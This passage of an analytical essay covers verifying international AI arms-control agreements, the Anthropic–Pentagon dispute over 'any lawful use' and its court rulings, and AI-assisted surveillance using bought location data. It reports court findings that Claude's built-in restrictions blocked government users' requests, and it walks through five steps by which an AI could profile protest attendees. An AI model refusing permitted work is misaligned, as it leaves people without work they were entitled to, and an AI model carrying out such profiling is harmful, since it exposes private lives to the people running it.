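which falls to zero at *p* = 25%. Inspections must therefore catch at least one violation in four. Now suppose that inspections that good expose secrets worth 6, and that the treaty saves the inspected state 5 in military spending. Signing would leave it worse off by 1, so there is no deal. If better tools cut the exposure to 3, signing leaves it better off by 2, and a deal becomes possible.

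To deter cheating, the detection rate must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With a penalty of 30, inspectors would have to catch 25% of violations if the gain were 10, but 75% if secretly building a far more capable AI were worth 90. The more decisive officials believe AI will be, the more intrusive the inspections they should demand.

### Battleships, palaces and missiles

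Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of military competition, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. The treaties needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Talks on limiting armies and air forces failed. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspections would have shown whether a state was complying. Britain resisted inspections. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

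In the most painful case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

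The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. Inspectors could also use neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). In the earlier example, this corresponds to better tools cutting the exposure from 6 to 3.

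Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A military may be sincere when it warns that inspections would expose secrets and still exaggerate the harm to the country, which is a reason for someone outside the military to assess the warning.

The INF case does not show how much better procedures mattered on their own, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted many kinds of agreements. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

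The theory also assumes that a state will act when it catches a cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) disputes this, arguing that the United States is usually reluctant to confront violators and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this: the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. If a state punishes only half of the violations it detects, and the cheat keeps its gain of 10 in the other half, the detection rate needed in the example doubles to 50%. This is a good reason to decide in advance how to respond to violations, but it is an argument against treaties only if governments cannot learn to do so.

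### Why AI is a hard case

The difficulty of verification depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. "Integration" is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

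| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: spying or restricted inspections suffice |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no treaties |

Nuclear power shows why both variables matter. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. States allow this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and the technology is everywhere, so inspections would have to be intrusive and would expose too much.

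They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a general-purpose model's intended use may lie deep in its code. AI is also likely to run in many military systems and commercial products, so an inspector who learned how one of them works might also learn about others. They conclude that efforts to control military AI face "insurmountable challenges".

That is a forecast, since AI was not among the technologies they rated. It also treats AI as one thing, although training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. A limit on large-scale computing would make cheating easier to detect, but inspections could still expose secrets. Technologies can also change category. Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets around 1970, when armies moved the missiles into silos while the rockets stayed on open launch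 pads.

Fujimoto and Benz point to a further problem that may be worse. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful, and methods for reading a network's internal workings have not matured enough to convince everyone. A government could hand over a model and its code and still leave inspectors unsure what the model would do in a war, contrary to Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a willing state can always make itself transparent enough.

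Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can observe an attack without inspecting the software behind it, although by then the damage is done. Some important rules would remain hard to check, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program chose the target. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the United States nor China has explained how the two leaders' understanding on human control of military decisions would work.

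### Two treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best evidence that rivals could cheat. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The full scale of the programme became clear only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

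The lack of checks also hurt the honest side, which could not prove its compliance. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials believed that it was secretly continuing its program and used that belief to justify their own work. The Soviet violation did limited harm to the United States because it had already decided that it did not need such weapons, but a state that gave up something it considered vital would have lost far more.

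Governments later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of talks, they had a draft protocol under which states would declare relevant sites, receive visits and submit to investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. That September, press reports revealed some of those defence secrets, including a classified biodefence project in which the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs.

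Both objections can be true, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, so a visit may reveal a company's methods and still miss a violation. But the United States compared the protocol with reliable verification, which was not available, when the real alternative was no verification at all. Even modest inspections would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

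The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded by banning only what states could monitor from a distance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from these tests, and distant instruments could detect the blast. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the negotiators left underground testing out of the treaty.

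The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, made their support conditional on four safeguards:

1. an active programme of underground tests;
2. modern nuclear laboratories that could keep their scientists;
3. the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

President Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

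Some of these safeguards made the treaty easier to trust. Better detection raised the chance of catching a cheat, and readiness to resume testing reduced what a cheat could gain. If readiness cuts the gain in the earlier example from 10 to 6, inspectors need to catch only about 17% of violations. But the safeguards also had a serious drawback. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. A similar AI treaty might ban a few visible activities and leave most of the competition unrestricted. The test ban also suggests that military leaders will accept a binding limit if they can monitor it themselves and remain able to resume what it bans.

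### How inspectors might check an AI agreement

Most current proposals start from the chips used to train and run large models. The most detailed is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND research institute. Under its approach, inspectors must check that a state has described its declared computing accurately and is using it within the rules, and that the state has no large undeclared computing. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if the state can hide another one.

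*Counting chips* takes advantage of a concentrated industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential machines for printing circuits. In the scheme that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in use are harder to track. Of 20.2 million worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

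Inspecting data centres would show whether the declared chips are there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors also install cameras pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as the most straightforward method, with the strongest precedents, but inspections take many people and cannot be continuous.

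*On-chip mechanisms* would make the chip itself record what it runs. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate of the code and data the chip ran. Confidential Computing could let an inspector test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Chipmakers already sell versions of both, but researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Baker and colleagues warn that a secure system might require replacing millions of chips, at a cost of about $120 billion for four million. Rivals would also have to trust each other's suppliers, and China has little reason to trust a monitor inside an American chip.

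Devices outside the chip avoid part of that problem, since both sides could examine them first. Some would sample the data passing between chips, and others would measure electricity use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. That would produce evidence about a known site but would not help find a hidden one.

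*Whistleblowers* need no new technology. Large models have been built by many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A treaty could give these employees regular private meetings with inspectors and reward them for reporting violations. But a secret military project would use a small, vetted staff under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who know enough to report anything.

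| Method | What it would detect | What it might reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips that never reach a monitored site | Who owns computing power, and where | Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would work today |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing, added or altered chips | Site security and other work in the building | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: usable now, except at the highest levels of assurance |
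| On-chip mechanisms | The code, data and models a chip ran | Ideally only a pass or fail, but a flaw could expose the model | Baker and colleagues: severe unsolved security problems |
| Devices outside the chip | Activity that does not match declarations | Data or power patterns, if someone tampers with the device | Baker and colleagues: possible to add to existing chips, but needs more research |
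| Whistleblowers | Any violation known to staff | Anything an employee says beyond the agreed subject | Baker and colleagues: simple to start, but of uncertain effect |

Current verification methods are most useful for establishing where chips are. Methods that would show what a chip is doing, while protecting its owner's secrets, either need years more work or have yet to face serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks, including interviews with staff and ordinary spying. They are confident because they found a plausible answer to each problem they identified, which is weaker evidence than a working system would be.

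Even a complete verification system would miss much of what worries people about military AI. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that narrow military applications may need far less computing power. A program that recognises tanks from a drone would probably fall below any practical threshold. These proposals could support an agreement on the most powerful general models, but they would do little to verify a ban on autonomous weapons.

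### What happens as training gets cheaper

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and better chips fit more computing into a smaller building. An agreement meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach must therefore lower its computing threshold over time. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the first check to fail would be the search for hidden sites.

A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites.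 The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need eight years to reach the highest limit. A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to identify reliably, could reach the lowest limit in about a month. The strictest treaty is therefore the hardest to verify, but a looser one would become obsolete sooner. If the computing needed for some dangerous ability fell threefold a year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years.

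These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state tries to hide chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, since they can combine satellite pictures with intercepted messages and informants. These agencies would also advise a government on whether a treaty was verifiable, and outsiders would have trouble checking their answer.

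Tracking new chips is more reliable, because inspectors can follow each one from the factory instead of searching for it. If tracking worked, hidden sites could contain only chips sold before the agreement, and those would age. The longer an agreement is delayed, the more untracked chips a cheat could use later. Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can keep a given AI capability out of reach for ever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up, which is a more modest and much more achievable aim than a permanent ban.

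### Starting without full verification

Some forms of cooperation do not require inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about what they call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come, and recommend confidence-building measures of this type, which reduce risk by sharing information without limiting weapons. Each government risks few secrets because it chooses what to share, but its rival learns only what that government wants it to know.

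Technical progress on verification will not produce a treaty on its own. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one, and doubts that they are today. Better verification may also make them more open, since officials are more likely to consider a deal they believe they could check. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

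Much of the preparation for verification requires no agreement with a rival. Baker and colleagues call for research money, trials in working data centres and contests in which experts try to defeat the monitoring devices, and they name DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a possible funder. A defence ministry that opposes an AI treaty as unverifiable can afford to pay for this work. If it declines to do so, verification is probably not its main objection.

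## The authority argument: governments, not companies, decide on military use

The authority argument would apply even to a country with no rivals. Citizens elect a government to defend them and can remove it if it does so badly, but they do not elect the directors of a software company. Defenders of this view say a supplier has no right to forbid an operation that the law allows and the chain of command orders.

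Supporters of government authority also argue that officers need to know before an operation what their equipment will do. A military system may combine products from dozens of suppliers, and if each product came with its own rules, the strictest would limit the whole system. Lawyers can also disagree about what phrases in these rules, such as "mass surveillance," mean, and the disagreement may emerge only once troops are in the field. In 2022 Elon Musk, by his own account, refused an emergency request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service around Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. His decision may have been right, but he made it as a private citizen during a war between other countries.

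Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, a commander's doubt about whether the software will work is a problem even if the supplier is not hostile and the software never fails.

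Anthropic accepted much of this argument. Dario Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued more narrowly for keeping two restrictions. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy some records about people that it would need a warrant to seize, and most people have been protected from scrutiny because reading those records takes so much labour. A model that can read them all removes that protection without any change in the law. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

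Anthropic objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably. That objection did not claim authority over the military, just as an aircraft maker does not claim it by warning that the wings will fail above a certain speed. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot can exceed the limit in an emergency, while a contract term forbids the use altogether. But if the Pentagon found the term unacceptable, it could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

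The authority argument is strongest against a supplier that interferes during an operation. It is much weaker against a term that both sides sign beforehand, because officers can plan around it. The argument also supports the authority of elected government as a whole, including Congress. Where Congress has passed no law, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive, the branch that wants to use the tool.

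### From the clause to the ultimatum

For two years the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's terms as a threat. While those terms were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude at the highest security level for unclassified work. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" in autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. A section of Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", extended this demand to all the department's AI contracts.

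The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reconstructed the talks from emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. The two exchanged draft terms from early December until 4 March, and the court found their tone respectful throughout, but Michael described two episodes that had alarmed him. In one, a meeting on 4 December, he said Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but requiring an officer to call a supplier during an operation would give the company the veto that the authority argument warns about.

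The other episode came during a military operation, when an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor questioned the use of Claude. The evidence before the court did not show whether the executive doubted the model's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

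At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners if it refused the clause. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

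The threats are hard to reconcile, because an official who expects a supplier to sabotage its product has no reason to force the supplier to deliver it. Both threats would make sense if officials worried only that the Pentagon had come to depend on a company that might refuse. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act allows the government to rewrite a software licence.

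Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump issued his order to every federal agency the next afternoon. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on commercial dealings.

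In the same month, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is so, Anthropic's limits would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, which objected mainly to letting a supplier impose them. The department could fairly reply that a military should not give up an option just because it has no current plan to use it.

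### Two designations, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress wrote them eight years apart and worded them differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
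| What the government may protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September) |

The designations restricted contractors less than Hegseth's post had threatened. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that, under § 3252, contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a contractor could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. But the Pentagon did order its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

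Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the directives from Trump and Hegseth, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the government-technology site MeriTalk reported, against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war.

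### The finding of retaliation

In the final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had very little evidence. The official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model does not change, so to update it Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

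The government offered no evidence against this account and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new model. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic itself was untrustworthy, a claim Michael had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

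Under the First Amendment, officials may not punish a company for its opinions on public questions. Once Anthropic had shown that its criticism was a substantial motive for the sanctions, the government had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the clause was sufficient reason. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The sanctions came the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

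She also found the government's logic flawed. The government said Anthropic could secretly alter Claude no matter what the contract allowed. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the danger, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

Michael's own conduct also weakened his case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded that officials were making a public example of Anthropic while pursuing a deal in private. Her reading fits the evidence better, since a department that expected sabotage would not have wanted a deal.

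Lin also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, and that a company arguing openly about a contract is not an "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Officials violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and they recorded no serious consideration of milder measures. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Anthropic lost on one constitutional claim, that Trump had no power to issue his order.

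### Influence over a model as a security risk

A month later, the majority in Washington gave much more weight to Anthropic's influence over how Claude behaves. The company trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and blocks certain tasks outright, such as helping to make biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, also cited the dispute about the military operation, which they thought had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In their view, the restrictions and the dispute together gave the department "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers.

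The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also concluded that the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to give notice before excluding a company, but lets it delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

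The majority has reason for concern, because training affects every answer a model gives and tests may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. A restriction built into the model also takes effect without anyone's consent, whereas a contract term only gives the supplier grounds to complain. But the same reasoning would apply to almost every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The majority can distinguish Anthropic from the others only by the company's open disagreement with the Pentagon, and singling it out for that reason is close to what Lin had called unlawful retaliation.

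The two courts also differed on the military operation. The majority saw continuing uncertainty, but Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had cleared the matter up before the designation. If she is right, one executive's awkward question is weak evidence that the software might fail.

Part of the conflict comes from the statutes. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and a supplier might "manipulate" a product without meaning to subvert anything. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Congress put "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that it had hostile acts in mind. But "any person" supports a broader reading, at least of who can pose a risk.

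The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which made a motive of punishment easier to see. Even so, both courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she had told the lawyers at the hearing in May, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show bad intent. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic. Only Thayer filed an outside brief for the government. People who file briefs are not a representative sample of the military, but this support for Anthropic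 makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the military and Silicon Valley.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains that suppliers no longer know what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

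The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot rely on the government-wide ban or the boycott, which Lin struck down.

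### What the other suppliers accepted

Axios reported that Anthropic was the only leading model maker to refuse "all lawful use". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

An "any lawful use" clause adds no limit, because the law already forbids unlawful uses. If Congress relaxes the law, or government lawyers decide that it permits more than they thought, the contract permits more as well. A company that wants a firmer limit has to ban specific uses in the contract, even if the law allows them. Anthropic's two exceptions did this, and the Pentagon objected to them for that reason.

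Some promises fall between these two kinds of term. A contract might, for example, require officials to follow Directive 3000.09 on human judgment in the use of force. If the contract refers to the directive as it stood at signing, the promise could survive a later change of policy. If it refers to whatever policy is in force, the Pentagon can change the limit without consulting the supplier. A promise not to conduct illegal surveillance is weaker still, because it doesn't restrict the lawful surveillance that worried Anthropic.

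OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal message to staff that reached the press. He ran a direct competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion needs independent support. A technical safeguard could in principle protect people better than a contract, because it can block a request before any harm occurs, but blocking a request could also fail a soldier during an operation. If the Pentagon accepted such a safeguard from OpenAI, it cannot have objected to Anthropic simply because a supplier had built limits into a model. If the safeguard could not block anything the Pentagon wanted to do, Amodei's description was fair.

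### How far a contract can bind a government

Anthropic's restrictions bound the Pentagon, at least formally, for as long as the Pentagon wanted Claude on those terms. Even then, Anthropic depended on the Pentagon's good faith. If Anthropic had somehow learned of a forbidden use, it could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

A court win for Anthropic would not restore the restrictions. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the company had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The lawsuits are about how much the government may punish a company for refusing.

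A supplier can afford to refuse the Pentagon if it risks losing only one contract, but Anthropic's punishment shows other suppliers that they could lose far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Pentagon with a penalty that also reaches subcontracts, and NSPM-11 separately orders agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly violate its policy. Companies that know their models' weaknesses now have more reason to keep quiet about them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* likewise predicts that the ruling will make contractors more careful about airing disputes with the department.

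Having a better product gave Anthropic some protection, but it did not lead the Pentagon to accept the company's two exceptions. In April Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. Officials evidently wanted the technology enough to keep dealing with a company that the Pentagon had called a threat.

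Anthropic's position would have been stronger if OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same terms, since the Pentagon would have had no equally good alternative. But the authority argument would also have been stronger, because a handful of companies acting together would in effect be setting defence policy, whereas the government can go elsewhere if only one company declines to sell. The government might then have actually used the Defense Production Act.

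The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon will give up a model it values, and pay to replace it, rather than let a supplier restrict lawful uses, but it does little to show that the Pentagon plans to spy on Americans or let Claude choose whom to kill. Members of Congress have introduced bills in response. A statute containing Anthropic's two limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and the objection to a supplier's veto would not apply because Congress would have set the limits.

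## Surveillance and the national security exemptions in AI law

A statute against mass surveillance would have to define surveillance, and American law mostly defines it by how the government obtains information. Investigators need a warrant to tap a phone, or to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Far fewer rules govern what an agency may infer from data it already holds or can buy.

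That gap matters more now that AI can read what agencies collect, as Amodei argued. A model can search messages in dozens of languages, link records that spell the same name differently, and summarise the results for an officer who asks a question in plain English. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that agencies can use AI to build an "exceedingly intimate portrait" of a person's private life. A limit on collection does not prevent this if the agency already has the data.

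### What a month of location data can reveal

Many phone apps, including weather apps and games, sell their users' locations to data brokers, who sell them on. A typical record has a time, a position and an advertising number that identifies the phone, but no name. Suppose an agency buys a month of records on a million phones, with 100 positions a day for each, or three billion in all. An official wants to know who attended a demonstration, and an AI system works through these steps:

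1. Find the phones that were in the square that afternoon. There are 5,000.
2. Find where each phone spends the night, and look up who lives there.
3. Use weekday positions to identify an employer, and other stops to identify a clinic, a mosque or a lawyer's office.
4. Find phones that often travel together, which probably belong to relatives or friends.
5. Add each person's public posts and write a one-page profile.

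An analyst who spent an hour on each of the 5,000 phones would need about two and a half working years. An AI system might finish in an afternoon. Nobody has tapped a phone or served an order on a company, so the rules on those activities do not apply.

Removing names gives little protection. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the movements of 1.5 million phone users and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Ordinary database software could already carry out the first four steps in 2013. Language models make the fifth step easy, and they let an officer with no training in data analysis ask for all five. They also add errors. Forty households may share one building, a position may be wrong by a street, and a fluent profile rarely shows which of its statements are guesses.

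American agencies do buy such data. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told the Senate in January that the FBI, the NSA and parts of the defence and homeland security departments had reportedly bought phone locations or other sensitive records. Advisers to the director of national intelligence wrote in 2022 that commercial data included information on "nearly everyone", and that the agencies did not fully know what they were buying. In March 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys location data, reversing what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023, according to The Washington Times (2026). FedScoop (2026) reported that when Senator Ron Wyden asked Patel to commit to stopping, Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools".

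In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week of location records from a phone company. Agency lawyers read the ruling as covering only records that the government forces a company to disclose, not records it buys. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers, who can buy the records and resell them to the government. The House passed a bill against such purchases in the last Congress, but it never became law.

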